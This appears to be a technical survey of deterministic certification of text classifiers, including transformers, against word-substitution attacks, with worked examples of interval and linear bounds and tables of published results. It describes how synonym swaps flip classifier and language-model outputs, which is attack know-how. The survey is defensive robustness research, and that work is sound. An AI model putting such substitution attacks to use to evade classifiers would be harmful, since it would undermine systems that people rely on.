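# Randomized and deterministic certification against word substitution: certified accuracy and cost

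## Word substitution attacks and what a certificate promises

A text classifier assigns a piece of text one of a fixed set of labels, such as positive or negative for a film review, or a topic for a news item. In a word substitution attack, someone tries to change that label by replacing words in the text, usually with words so close in meaning that a human reader would notice no difference. The number and order of the words stay the same. A certificate is a proof that no such attack can succeed on a given text. Two kinds of procedure produce certificates. One calculates bounds on a neural network's outputs, and the other takes a vote over many randomly altered copies of the text. They differ in what they guarantee, which models they suit and how much computing they need.

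*Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the attack with a review containing the words "made one of the best films", which a neural network labels positive. Replacing "made" with "delivered", "best" with "better" and "films" with "movies" flips the label to negative. Sometimes changing a single word is enough. One of the paper's networks labeled a review beginning "I've finally found a movie worse than" negative, but labeled it positive when "found" was replaced with "discovered".

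The obvious check is to run the classifier on every permitted variant, but the number of variants grows exponentially with the number of replaceable words. For the fragment above, Jia and colleagues list two substitutes for "made", four for "best" and three for "films", so with the original words there are 3 × 5 × 4 = 60 variants. Three options at each of 65 positions give about 10³¹, the median for the film reviews in their test data; the maximum is 10²⁷¹. At a billion variants per second, checking the median review would take about 300 trillion years.

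Enumeration works when the texts are short and the attacker may change only a few words. Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019), in *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, counted at most 49 variants per sentence with one replaced word, 674 with two and 5,136 with three, but had to give up enumeration at six.

Another shortcut would be to make the classifier treat all synonyms as the same word. Jia and colleagues found that, because near-synonyms form chains, this would put 19,122 words of a 50,000-word vocabulary into one class, including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible".

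### How classifiers represent words

A neural network works on numbers, so it first turns each word into a word vector, a list of perhaps 300 numbers learned from large amounts of text. Words that occur in similar contexts get nearby vectors. Because antonyms also occur in similar contexts, researchers who need synonyms often use "counter-fitted" vectors, which are adjusted to pull synonyms together and push antonyms apart. The simpler networks then average the vectors (a bag-of-words model), slide filters over a few neighbouring words at a time (a convolutional network, or CNN), or read the words in order while updating a memory (an LSTM).

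A transformer instead recomputes each word's vector in every layer as a weighted mixture of the vectors of all the words in the text. The weights, known as attention, depend on those vectors. BERT is a transformer trained on unlabelled text to predict words hidden behind a mask marker. Its users then train it further on labelled examples of their own task. Today's large language models are much bigger transformers.

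Better models are still vulnerable to word substitution. *SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) reports that BERT's accuracy on film reviews fell from 91% to 20.1% under a word substitution attack. *CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which replacing "thoughtful" with "polite" in a comment on an airline can turn a large language model's positive judgement into a wrong one. In *Same Meaning, Different Scores* (Kostić, Fallon and colleagues, 2026), the scores of 23 language models on the multiple-choice knowledge test MMLU fell by an average of 7.72 percentage points after a language model rewrote the questions with synonyms. These synonyms were not chosen to cause the most damage, so a real attacker might do more harm. However, part of the drop may reflect spoiled questions. One rewrite changed the answer "Hierarchy of needs" to "Ladder of necessities", which loses the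 technical term.

### Two attackers

Every certificate is relative to a set of permitted changes, and the published results rest on two quite different sets.

The synonym-table attacker can replace every word of the text, but only with substitutes that a fixed table lists for that word. If the text has words x₁ to x_L and S(xᵢ) is the set containing xᵢ and its listed substitutes, the number of variants is the product of the sizes of these sets. Jia and colleagues and Ye and colleagues both certify against this attacker. Jia and colleagues start from a word's eight nearest neighbours in a counter-fitted vector space, drop those beyond a distance limit, and use a language model to reject substitutes that make the sentence implausible. Ye and colleagues allow any word whose vector has a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to the original word's vector. Because the tables differ, a result obtained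 with one does not automatically hold for the other.

The word-budget attacker may replace up to d words with anything, including misspellings. Zeng, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]*, adopt this attacker because a defender cannot control which synonym table an adversary uses. Existing attacks take substitutes from tables with up to 50 per word, or generate them with BERT during the attack. Wang and colleagues apply the same attacker to large language models.

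A score against one of these attackers does not apply to the other, because neither set of variants contains the other. In a 200-word review, the synonym-table attacker may alter a hundred words. A word-budget attacker with a budget of five may alter only five, but may turn "good" into "terrible", which no sensible synonym table permits. The number of variants does not settle which attacker is stronger either. Two free replacements in a 40-word text, from a vocabulary of 50,000, give about two trillion variants, far fewer than the 10³¹ a synonym table can allow, yet two well-chosen words can reverse what the text means.

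For that reason, the word-budget certificate is an odd requirement for short sentiment texts. Zeng and colleagues give "A worthwhile way to spend two hours" as one example of a positive sentence. With a budget of one word, an attacker may replace "worthwhile" with "miserable", and a certificate then requires the classifier to keep predicting "positive" when any reader would say "negative". Zeng and colleagues define a genuine attack as one that leaves the human label unchanged, but their proof doesn't use that condition, so it must also cover substitutions that reverse the label.

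Results do carry over when at most d words of a text have entries in the table, because a certificate for budget d then covers all the table's variants too. Long reviews rarely qualify, since dozens of their words have entries. Huang and colleagues combine both limits, allowing only a few replacements, all from a synonym list. A certificate for the same list with any number of replacements, or for the same number of replacements with any words, would also cover their attacker.

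The synonym tables also contain words that are not synonyms. Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, looked up the 30 nearest neighbours of attacked words in a counter-fitted space in the dictionary database WordNet. On average, only 1.23 of the 30 were synonyms, and only 0.22 were synonyms in the sense that the sentence required. Crowd workers in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (2021) likewise tended to disagree that the substitutes chosen by several attacks kept the meaning. Tables of eight close neighbours should be cleaner than lists of 30, but their entries are still not all synonyms. A certificate over such a table therefore covers many replacements that no careful attacker would choose, which makes it harder to obtain than necessary. It also does not cover good paraphrases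 missing from the table, or inserted and deleted words.

### Certificates and the accuracy measures

A certificate for a text x shows that the classifier f gives f(x′) = f(x) for every variant x′ the attacker is permitted to make. It applies only to that text, classifier and attacker. The certified label can still be wrong, because a classifier can give a text and all its variants the same incorrect label.

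Four measures score a classifier on a whole test set. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered texts that it labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it labels correctly under every permitted substitution. This is the measure of most interest, but nobody can compute it directly for long texts. Accuracy under attack is the share that it still labels correctly after a particular attack. Certified accuracy is the share that it labels correctly and for which a procedure has found a certificate.

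A toy test set of ten texts shows how they relate.

| Texts | Correct as they stand | Attack finds a flip | Some permitted variant flips the label | Certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | yes | no | no | yes |
| 5–6 | yes | no | no | no |
| 7 | yes | no | yes | no |
| 8–9 | yes | yes | yes | no |
| 10 | no | – | – | no |

Clean accuracy is 90%. The attack breaks texts 8 and 9, so accuracy under attack is 70%. It missed the variant that breaks text 7, so robust accuracy is 60%. The certification procedure certifies only texts 1 to 4, so certified accuracy is 40%. Someone who cannot enumerate the variants cannot fill in the fourth column and knows only that robust accuracy lies between 40% and 70%.

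The narrower the interval between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack, the more precisely we know robust accuracy. For a CNN that Jia and colleagues trained specifically for certification, certified accuracy on film reviews was 74.2% and accuracy under attack was 75.0%, so robust accuracy is known to within 0.8 percentage points. For a CNN trained on randomly substituted copies of its training texts, the figures were 0.3% and 35.2%. We can't tell from these two numbers whether that network is fragile or the certification method is too crude for it.

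Huang and colleagues' exhaustive checks show that accuracy under attack can greatly overstate true robust accuracy. With up to three synonym replacements per sentence, a network trained for certification scored 77.2% under attack and 76.5% under full enumeration. With up to three typing errors, which can give a sentence over 1.4 million variants, a network trained to withstand the attack scored 74.9% under that attack, but its true robust accuracy was 25.8%.

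Papers use these terms inconsistently. Zeng and colleagues use "robust accuracy" to mean accuracy under one attack. Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026), in *S-GBT*, report a "certified robust accuracy" of 90.7% on a set of questions sorted by topic, but this is also accuracy under one attack, measured only on texts that the network classified correctly before the attack. Clean accuracy was 63.3%, so accuracy under attack over all texts is about 57%. That figure is an upper bound on robust accuracy, whereas a certified figure would be a lower bound.

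### Soundness and completeness

A certification procedure is sound if it never certifies a text whose predicted label some permitted variant would change, and complete if it certifies every robust text. In the toy set, certifying text 7 would violate soundness, and the missing certificates for texts 5 and 6 violate completeness. A procedure that certifies nothing is still sound. Enumerating every permitted variant is both sound and complete, but takes too much computation to be practical.

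*SoK* (Li, Xie and Li, 2020), a survey of certification methods for neural networks, explains that complete verification is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves all large cases in reasonable time. Practical methods for large networks therefore give up completeness and leave some robust texts uncertified. An attack can prove that a text is not robust by finding a flip, but its failure to find one doesn't prove that the text is robust.

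Li and colleagues also separate deterministic verification, which issues no false certificates, from probabilistic verification, which may certify a non-robust text with a probability of at most α, fixed in advance by the user. At α = 0.05, up to one in twenty non-robust texts could receive a false certificate on average, so certified accuracy is not a guaranteed lower bound on robust accuracy.

### The test sets

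Four collections of English text supply most of the published numbers.

| Test set | Task | Labels | Typical length |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | sentiment of a film review | 2 | up to hundreds of words |
| SST-2 (Stanford Sentiment Treebank) | sentiment of one sentence from a film review | 2 | about 19 words |
| AG News | topic of a news item: world, sports, business, science and technology | 4 | about 40 words |
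| SNLI (Stanford Natural Language Inference) | whether one sentence entails, contradicts or is neutral towards another | 3 | two short sentences |

The lengths for SST-2 and AG News are estimated from Zeng and colleagues' results, which give certified budgets both in words and as a percentage of the text. In SNLI the attacker usually may change only the second sentence, the hypothesis, so there is little text to change.

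Longer texts help the synonym-table attacker but hinder the word-budget attacker. Each additional word with listed synonyms multiplies the synonym-table attacker's options. With a budget of two words, the word-budget attacker can change a tenth of an SST-2 sentence but under one percent of a 250-word review, which leaves plenty of evidence intact. The task also matters, because a single adjective may determine the sentiment of a sentence, whereas many of the words in a news item usually indicate its topic.

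Small differences between scores may be due to sampling error. IMDB has 25,000 test reviews, but attacks on long texts are slow, and Jia and colleagues evaluated 1,000 of them. A score near 75% on 1,000 texts has a sampling margin of about 2.7 points either way.

### Two routes to a certificate

Huang and colleagues and Jia and colleagues both brought deterministic certification to text classification in 2019. This method encloses all permitted variants of a text in a region of vector space and computes guaranteed limits on the network's outputs over that region. The text is certified if the lower limit on the correct label's score exceeds the upper limit on every other label's score. The method needs access to the network's weights, and its limits tend to loosen as the network gets deeper. Randomized smoothing, used by Ye and colleagues and by Zeng and colleagues, needs only the labels that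 a base classifier returns for many randomly altered copies of the text. A sufficiently clear majority among those labels yields a guarantee at a chosen confidence. This works with both BERT and a small CNN, but the guarantee applies to the smoothed classifier, which answers by majority vote and so must run the base classifier many times for every input.

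## Interval bound propagation on text classifiers

Interval bound propagation (IBP) replaces every number inside a network with a lower and an upper limit that hold for all permitted variants of the text. The method came from image classification, where an attacker may brighten or darken each pixel slightly, so the input already consists of intervals. Words are different, because an attacker can choose "film" or "movie" but nothing in between. Jia and colleagues therefore draw the smallest box that contains the vectors of a word and all its listed substitutes. If φ(w)ⱼ is coordinate j of the vector of word w, the limits of the box in that coordinate are

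ℓⱼ = min φ(w)ⱼ and uⱼ = max φ(w)ⱼ,

where w ranges over the original word and its substitutes.

Suppose a text consists of one word with the vector (1.0, 0.4), and its two substitutes have the vectors (0.8, 0.1) and (0.9, 0.2). The classifier computes the score 2a − b − 1.35 from the coordinates a and b, and predicts "positive" if the score is above zero. The three words score 0.25, 0.15 and 0.25, so no substitution changes the label. But the box contains every point with a between 0.8 and 1.0 and b between 0.1 and 0.4, and its lowest-scoring corner, (0.8, 0.4), scores 1.6 − 0.4 − 1.35 = −0.15. No word has that vector, but the bound must cover the whole box, so IBP can't certify the text even though it is robust.

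In a longer text, every position has its own box, and together these boxes enclose all the variants, however many there are.

### Rules for each operation

An affine layer multiplies its inputs by fixed weights and adds a constant. Averaging word vectors and sliding a filter over them are both affine operations. If input j has midpoint mⱼ and half-width rⱼ, the output has

midpoint Σ aⱼmⱼ + b and half-width Σ |aⱼ|rⱼ,

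where the aⱼ are the weights and b is the constant. In the example the midpoints are 0.9 and 0.25 and the half-widths 0.1 and 0.15. The score therefore has midpoint 1.8 − 0.25 − 1.35 = 0.2 and half-width 0.2 + 0.15 = 0.35, which gives the interval from −0.15 to 0.55.

Activation functions such as ReLU (which turns negative numbers into zero), the sigmoid and tanh never decrease as their input grows, so applying the function to both ends of the input interval gives the output interval. For example, ReLU turns [−0.15, 0.55] into [0, 0.55].

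Jia and colleagues added rules for two operations that text models need. LSTMs multiply activations to control what stays in memory, and attention multiplies vectors to compare words. A product takes its extreme values at the ends of the two intervals, so the rule multiplies each end of one interval by each end of the other and keeps the smallest and largest results. For [−1, 2] and [3, 4], the four products are −3, −4, 6 and 8, which gives [−4, 8]. This interval is exact if the two factors vary independently, but too wide if they depend on the same word. For example, the rule gives [−2, 4] for the square of a number in [−1, 2], although a square is never negative.

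Softmax turns a list of scores into positive weights that add up to one. A word's weight is largest when its own score is at its upper limit and all the others are at their lower limits:

u = exp(u_c) / (exp(u_c) + Σ exp(ℓⱼ)), summed over all j other than c.

A word's weight is smallest when its own score is at its lower limit and the other words' scores are at their upper limits. For two words whose scores both lie in [0, 1], each weight lies between 0.27 and 0.73. The weights add up to one, so they can't both be 0.73, but the next layer receives a separate interval for each, which allows this impossible case.

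After the last layer, IBP checks whether the predicted label stays the same in the worst case. With a single score for two labels, the lower limit must be above zero for "positive" or the upper limit below zero for "negative". With several labels, the predicted label's lower limit must exceed every other label's upper limit. Bounding each score separately can again lose precision. If an activation h lies in [0, 1] and two labels score 3h + 1 and 3h, their intervals [1, 4] and [0, 3] overlap, although the first score is always exactly one higher. Bounding the difference between the scores as part of the last affine layer avoids this loss.

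### Training a network to be certifiable

Applied to an ordinarily trained network, IBP certifies almost nothing. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, found a remedy for image classifiers: include the bound in the training loss, so that the network's weights adjust until the bound is tight. Jia and colleagues minimize

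(1 − κ) × ordinary loss + κ × worst-case loss,

where the worst-case loss is the largest loss that the final intervals allow, and κ is a weight between 0 and 1. In the example, the usual loss for a two-label classifier is ln(1 + e⁻ˢ) for a positive text with score s. The original word scores 0.25 and has a loss of 0.58, while the lower limit of −0.15 gives a worst-case loss of 0.77. With κ = 0.8, the value that Jia and colleagues use on IMDB, the combined loss is 0.73. Training can reduce it by raising the score or by narrowing the interval.

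Starting with full-sized boxes makes this hard to optimize, so training begins with boxes shrunk to the original word vectors and gradually enlarges them by raising a scale factor ε from 0 to 1. At ε = 0.5, the example's box extends halfway from (1.0, 0.4) to its full-sized limits, so a lies in [0.9, 1.0] and b in [0.25, 0.4]. The lowest score is then 0.05, and the text passes.

The evidence for this schedule is mixed. On 1,000 development reviews, using full-sized boxes from the start lowered certified accuracy from 72.5% to 67.6% for the CNN and from 68.8% to 46.6% for the bag-of-words model. But when Jia and colleagues also kept κ constant instead of increasing it, the bag-of-words model reached 66.3%, close to its original score. For that model, the interaction between the two settings evidently matters more than gradual enlargement.

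A learned layer on the word vectors proved essential. The networks start from GloVe vectors, which are widely used pretrained word vectors, and pass each one through a trainable affine layer and a ReLU before IBP draws the box. The example shows why this helps. Suppose the layer learns to compute c = 2a − b. The three words then have c = 1.6, 1.5 and 1.6, so the box is [1.5, 1.6] and the score c − 1.35 lies between 0.15 and 0.25. These bounds are exact. If IBP instead draws the box around the original vectors and passes that box through the layer, c lies in [1.2, 1.9], and the lower limit on the score is −0.15 again.

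Jia and colleagues could not train a CNN to more than 52.2% certified accuracy without the layer, or with the box drawn before it. A classifier that labels every review "positive" has a certified accuracy of about 50% on a balanced test set, because substitutions never change its output. With certified training, the layer made the boxes narrower, relative to the spread of the vocabulary, for 78.2% of the words that have substitutes, compared with 54.5% with ordinary training.

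### Results on film reviews and entailment

Jia and colleagues compared certified training with ordinary training and with data augmentation, which adds four copies of each training text with randomly substituted words. They attacked the networks with a genetic algorithm that mutates and combines a population of 60 altered texts over 40 rounds. The table shows accuracy under this attack before the slash and certified accuracy after it, both in percent.

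| Test set and network | Ordinary training | Data augmentation | Certified training |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, bag of words | 9.6 / 0.8 | 34.6 / 3.5 | 70.5 / 68.9 |
| IMDB, CNN | 7.9 / 0.1 | 35.2 / 0.3 | 75.0 / 74.2 |
| IMDB, LSTM | 6.9 / 0.0 | 33.0 / 0.0 | 64.7 / 63.0 |
| SNLI, bag of words | 40.5 / 2.3 | 68.5 / 7.7 | 75.0 / 72.7 |
| SNLI, decomposable attention | 40.3 / 1.4 | 70.8 / 1.4 | 73.7 / 72.4 |

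Decomposable attention is a small network that uses attention to match the words of one sentence with those of the other. It has far fewer layers than a transformer, so its results are weak evidence of how IBP would perform on BERT. On SNLI, where the hypotheses are short, data augmentation comes within about three to seven points of certified training's accuracy under attack, so the main advantage of certified training there is that it yields proofs. On IMDB, certified training also more than doubles the CNN's accuracy under attack compared with data augmentation, because the random copies used for augmentation cover only a tiny part of the variants of a long review.

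Certified training lowered the CNN's clean accuracy from 89% to 81% on IMDB and the bag-of-words model's from 83% to 79% on SNLI. Ordinary overfitting doesn't explain the CNN's drop, because the certifiably trained CNN classified only 86% of its own training reviews correctly, a smaller share than the ordinary CNN got right on unseen reviews. Making the certifiably trained CNN wider or deeper didn't help.

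The remaining errors are milder. Among the reviews that an attack could flip, the certifiably trained CNN had given the correct label more than 70% confidence before the attack in only 14% of cases, compared with 92% for the ordinary CNN. The attack also either succeeded after changing a couple of words or failed. Attacks that relied on many small changes were common against the ordinary CNN but almost disappeared against the certifiably trained one.

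Two choices in the setup affect these figures. Jia and colleagues deleted all words outside a 50,000-word vocabulary, because the attacker has no substitutes for them and a network could otherwise become "robust" by relying on them. They also trained against every neighbour in the synonym table but applied the language-model filter only at test time, so the attacker had fewer substitutions available at test time than in training.

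A recent rerun was less successful. In *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) trained small networks on IMDB against substitutes chosen by nearly the same rule. Averaged over three training runs, their CNN reached 82.3% clean and 52.8% certified accuracy, and their bag-of-words model reached 83.4% and 59.7%. Their LSTM gave every review the same label, so its clean and certified accuracy were both 47.4%, the share of reviews with that label.

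The training schedule probably accounts for much of the difference. When Xie and Alanwar switched to a linear schedule modelled on that of Jia and colleagues, the clean accuracy of one recurrent network rose from 67.6% to about 84%. A version of that network with an added robustness term for long inputs had a certified accuracy of about 75%, similar to that of the 2019 CNN. They did not report this comparison for their own CNN. IBP training can evidently match the original result, but an unsuitable schedule can lower accuracy by twenty points.

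*Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* (2025) presents a deterministic method that bounds the derivatives of a network's output with respect to its inputs and penalizes large bounds during training. The paper reports a "certified robust accuracy" of 84.3% on IMDB, about 16.7 points above IBP. This figure may not be comparable with the 74.2% above, because Bouri and colleagues, who extend the method, use the same phrase for accuracy under an attack.

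Their extension also bounds second derivatives. If M bounds the first derivatives, T the second derivatives, and δ is the change in the input, the output changes by at most

Σ Mⱼ|δⱼ| + ½ Σ Tⱼₖ|δⱼ||δₖ|.

But M already bounds the slope everywhere in the input region. If that region is convex, as a box is, the first sum alone is a valid limit, and adding the second only loosens it. Any gain must therefore come from the extra penalty's effect on training.

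### Certifying a limited number of replacements

A box around each word is appropriate when an attacker may replace every word. If the attacker may replace only three, the boxes also contain texts in which every word has changed, which makes the bound looser than necessary. Huang and colleagues therefore use a simplex, the set of all weighted averages of a list of corner points.

For a budget of one replacement, the corners are the original sentence x and every sentence pₘ that differs from it by one permitted replacement. For a budget of d, each corner moves d times as far from the original:

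vₘ = x + d(pₘ − x).

This shape contains every sentence with up to d replacements. A sentence with k replacements has the vector x + Σ(pₘ − x), summed over its k changes, which equals (1 − k/d)x + (1/d)Σvₘ. The weights are non-negative and add up to one, so this vector is a weighted average of corners.

The procedure bounds the first layer by evaluating it at each corner of the simplex and recording the smallest and largest value of every activation. It applies the usual interval rules from the second layer onward. If a neuron takes 20 words as input and each replacement can raise its value by at most 0.1, using a separate box for each word allows a total increase of at least 2.0, whereas the simplex for three replacements allows 0.3.

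However, the simplex also has weaknesses. It counts the most harmful single replacement d times, even if only one word in the sentence has such a substitute. The experiments also use CNNs, in which each first-layer neuron reads a few neighbouring symbols. After that layer, each neuron has a separate interval that respects the budget, but together the intervals allow three replacements near the beginning and three more near the end, which exceeds the budget for the whole sentence.

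Huang and colleagues tested synonym replacements on SST-2, with substitutes from a paraphrase database that had the same part of speech as the original word. They also tested typing errors, in which the attacker may replace a character with a neighbouring one on the keyboard, on SST-2 and AG News. They tested AG News only with typing errors, so those results don't bear on word substitution. They trained for up to three replacements and tested with budgets of one to six.

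For small budgets, exhaustive search gives each network's true robust accuracy, so the networks can be compared on it. The table shows clean accuracy before the slash and robust accuracy after it, in percent, for up to three replacements on SST-2 and two on AG News. Adversarial training adds examples produced by an attack to the training data.

| Training | SST-2, synonyms | SST-2, typing errors | AG News, typing errors |
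|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.8 / 69.8 | 79.8 / 10.3 | 89.5 / 65.1 |
| Data augmentation | 85.4 / 71.6 | 79.8 / 13.7 | 88.4 / 72.0 |
| Adversarial | 85.0 / 74.6 | 79.0 / 25.8 | 90.5 / 81.6 |
| Certified (IBP) | 81.7 / 76.5 | 74.2 / 73.1 | 87.6 / 87.1 |

Certified training helps most when the attacker has many options. With typing errors on SST-2, it achieves 73.1% robust accuracy, compared with 25.8% for adversarial training, but its clean accuracy is 4.8 points lower. With synonyms, robust accuracy is only 1.9 points higher, or about 35 of the 1,821 test sentences, and clean accuracy is 3.3 points lower. Few words in a short sentence have synonyms in the database, so even the ordinary network is fairly robust.

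For the certifiably trained networks, IBP's verified accuracy comes close to these figures. On AG News, where exhaustive search must check up to 260,282 variants of a single item, Huang and colleagues found that the IBP bounds almost matched the exhaustive search results. For the other networks, IBP verified far fewer texts than were robust, partly because the GloVe vectors of synonyms can be far apart, which makes the simplex large. Switching to counter-fitted vectors increased the share of sentences that IBP could verify by up to 33.2%.

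The simplex relies on every word or character keeping its position. An insertion or deletion shifts everything after it, so several edits no longer combine as substitutions do. *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (2025) covers character insertions and deletions as well as substitutions. In its tests, IBP worked only for a single edit and needed as much computation as checking every variant.

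### Why bounds loosen with depth

IBP bounds each activation separately, so it discards how a layer's activations depend on one another, and later layers can't recover that information. Suppose two inputs x and y each lie in [−1, 1]. The first layer computes s = x + y and t = x − y, which both lie in [−2, 2]. The second layer computes s + t, which equals 2x and therefore lies in [−2, 2], but IBP treats s and t as independent and returns [−4, 4]. If the second layer also computes s − t, which equals 2y, this pair of layers can be repeated, and each repetition doubles the ratio of the IBP interval's width to the true width. After 24 layers, the interval is 4,096 times as wide as the true range.

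*Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (Mao, Müller et al., 2023) gives the general formula for networks made only of linear layers. With weight matrices W₁ to W_L and inputs that vary by ±r, the true half-widths of the outputs are |W_L⋯W₁|r, while IBP computes |W_L|⋯|W₁|r. IBP takes the absolute value of every matrix entry before multiplying, so it misses the cancellation between positive and negative contributions in the true product. For randomly initialized networks, the ratio of the true width to the IBP width shrinks exponentially with the number of layers.

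Certified training counteracts this by steering the weights towards values for which little cancels. The bound of a two-layer linear network is exact only if, for each input-output pair, all paths through the hidden layer contribute with the same sign. Mao and colleagues show that, with 100 inputs, 100 outputs and no zero weights, this condition leaves only 199 of the 10,000 signs in the combined matrix free to choose. Their experiments with nonlinear networks are consistent with this. IBP training made the bounds much tighter but reduced clean accuracy, and extra width improved certified accuracy while extra depth did not. The same restriction may explain why the certifiably trained CNN of Jia and colleagues could not fit its training data.

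A method with tighter bounds doesn't necessarily certify more inputs on a network trained with IBP. Xie and Alanwar applied a linear relaxation to a recurrent network trained this way. The relaxation bounds each nonlinear operation between two linear functions, which preserves some of the dependence between activations. It certified 13 of 30 short reviews, while plain IBP certified 17. The sample is small, but IBP also certified more reviews on a second architecture, 18 compared with 11 for the relaxation.

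A recurrent network takes one step per word, so a long text has the same effect as a deep network. Xie and Alanwar give an example with two memory values, p and q, which each step replaces with 0.6(p + q) and 0.6(q − p). Each step shortens the vector (p, q) by 15% but widens the IBP interval by 20%. They measured the same pattern in LSTMs and the closely related GRUs after ordinary training. The effect of a small change in the input faded over time, while the interval around it grew by 17% to 130% per word.

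Length alone doesn't make the intervals loose. If each memory value is only multiplied by a non-negative factor that doesn't depend on the memory, as in some newer recurrent networks, carrying the intervals from word to word adds no looseness beyond what arises in computing each step's factors and inputs. Certified training can also produce useful bounds for an LSTM in simple cases. Jia and colleagues trained one to decide whether the first and last words of a sequence were the same while an attacker could replace all the words between them with anything. It reached 100% certified accuracy on sequences of at most ten words.

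Transformers have many layers, each with products and a softmax. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) reports no IBP score for BERT because the intervals became too wide to use.

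## Deterministic certificates for transformers

Intervals become too wide in transformers, so several groups have built verifiers that track how activations depend on one another. These verifiers produce usable bounds for networks of six or more layers. But most published results give the distance a single word's vector can move before the proof fails, which is not yet a certificate against word substitution.

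### Why self-attention is hard to bound

An attention layer computes three vectors for each word: a query q, a key k and a value v. All three are affine functions of the word's current vector, so they are easy to bound. The layer then multiplies the query of word i by the key of word j, coordinate by coordinate, and adds up the products to get a score for the pair. Softmax turns the scores of word i into weights wᵢ₁ to wᵢ_L, and the layer's output for word i is

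Σ wᵢⱼvⱼ, summed over all words j.

In attention, both factors of each product depend on the text, first when queries are multiplied by keys and again when attention weights are multiplied by values. An attacker who replaces one word can therefore change both factors at once, but the interval rule for products treats them as independent. In most other layers, one factor of every product is a fixed network weight.

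Softmax makes this worse. In the earlier example with two words, each weight lay between 0.27 and 0.73. If both values are exactly 10, the output is always 10, because the weights add up to one. Interval arithmetic bounds each weight separately, so it returns a range from 5.4 to 14.6.

Attention also spreads uncertainty quickly. Changing one word can change the vectors of all the words in the text after a single attention layer, whereas a convolutional filter spreads the change only to neighbouring words.

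### Linear bounds for products and softmax

A linear relaxation bounds each activation below and above with linear functions of the input instead of numbers, so terms can still cancel. In the earlier example with s = x + y and t = x − y, the verifier adds s and t and gets exactly 2x, whereas intervals gave a range twice as wide.

Linear upper and lower bounds approximate each nonlinear operation. For a ReLU whose input h ranges from a negative l to a positive u, the upper bound is the line through the ReLU's values at l and u, and the lower bound can be αh for any α between 0 and 1.

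For a product, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness Verification for Transformers*, use a plane on each side. If x lies in [lₓ, uₓ] and y in [l_y, u_y], then (x − lₓ)(y − l_y) cannot be negative, and neither can (x − lₓ)(u_y − y). Multiplying these out gives

l_y·x + lₓ·y − lₓl_y ≤ xy ≤ u_y·x + lₓ·y − lₓu_y.

They prove that no other plane lies closer to the product on average over the box.

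For x in [−1, 2] and y in [3, 4], the product xy lies between the planes 3x − y + 3 and 4x − y + 4. At the corner x = 2, y = 4, the product is 8, the upper plane gives 8 and the lower plane gives 5. Over the whole box the planes range from −4 to 9, which is slightly wider than the interval rule's −4 to 8. The planes help when a later layer combines the product with another term that depends on the same inputs. If that layer computes xy − 3x, the planes become 3 − y and x − y + 4, so the result lies between −1 and 3. The true range is −1 to 2, and interval arithmetic gives −10 to 11.

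Shi and colleagues break softmax into simple steps. They bound each exponential between two lines, add the bounds, bound the reciprocal of the sum between two lines, and use the planes to bound the product of the exponential and the reciprocal. The lower bound on the sum must stay above zero, or the reciprocal has no finite upper bound. For a score h between 0 and 4, the tangent to the exponential at the midpoint is e²(h − 1), which is negative for scores below 1. The verifier therefore moves the point of contact to just under one unit above the lower limit. This keeps the tangent positive but makes it a poor fit for high scores, and the looseness at each step carries into the next.

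### CROWN-BaF and the certified radius

A verifier can carry the linear functions forward from the input, or start at the output and substitute backward, layer by layer, until only word vectors remain. Going backward usually gives tighter bounds. *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond* (Xu, Shi and colleagues, 2020) works through a small ReLU network whose true output range is −33 to 18.9. Interval bounds give −56 to 32, forward linear bounds give −56 to 24.3, and backward linear bounds give −42 to 24.3.

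In a transformer, a purely backward pass has to track every pair of positions. Shi and colleagues therefore propagate bounds forward through the attention layers and backward through everything else, a method later papers call CROWN-BaF, for "backward and forward". It is almost as precise as the purely backward version. In a small test that perturbed one word, it certified an average distance of 0.946, compared with 0.947 for the purely backward version and 0.599 for the purely forward one.

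These distances are certified radii. The verifier lets one word's vector move anywhere within a distance ε of its original position, keeps the other words fixed, and searches for the largest ε at which it can prove that the label stays the same. Papers measure the distance as the straight-line distance (ℓ2), the sum of the absolute changes in all coordinates (ℓ1), or the largest absolute change in any coordinate (ℓ∞).

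Shi and colleagues trained transformers of one to three layers, with vectors of 256 numbers, on SST and on Yelp, a collection of business reviews labelled positive or negative. They left out the division by the standard deviation that transformers normally apply to their activations, because it loosens the bounds and removing it hardly affects accuracy. For ten correctly classified test sentences of at most 32 words, they computed a radius for every word. They also tried every word in the vocabulary at each position to find the nearest one that changed the label. The table shows average ℓ2 distances.

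| Test set and layers | Intervals | CROWN-BaF | Nearest label-changing word |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST, 1 | 0.00027 | 0.454 | 0.658 |
| SST, 2 | 0.00000038 | 0.315 | 0.628 |
| SST, 3 | 0.00000000067 | 0.173 | 0.590 |
| Yelp, 1 | 0.00031 | 0.483 | 1.005 |
| Yelp, 2 | 0.00000022 | 0.149 | 1.103 |
| Yelp, 3 | 0.00000000071 | 0.072 | 1.090 |

Each extra layer divides the interval radius by several hundred or more. The CROWN-BaF radius shrinks much less, but on Yelp it still falls from 48% to 7% of the distance to the nearest label-changing word, while that distance hardly changes. The CROWN-BaF bounds are getting looser, and the networks aren't obviously becoming more fragile. Loose bounds may not explain the whole gap between the radius and the word distance, since a point that is not a word could flip the label at a shorter distance.

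Perturbing two words at once reduced the average certified radius on the three-layer Yelp model to 0.035, on sentences of at most 16 words. Shi and colleagues left out BERT because they considered it too hard to verify tightly with the methods of the time.

### When a ball covers the synonyms

A certified ball around a word's vector covers all of the word's synonyms only if its radius is at least the distance to the farthest synonym. If this holds at every position in a text, the text is certified against any single replacement from the synonym table. Certifying against several replacements requires a proof that allows several vectors to change at once.

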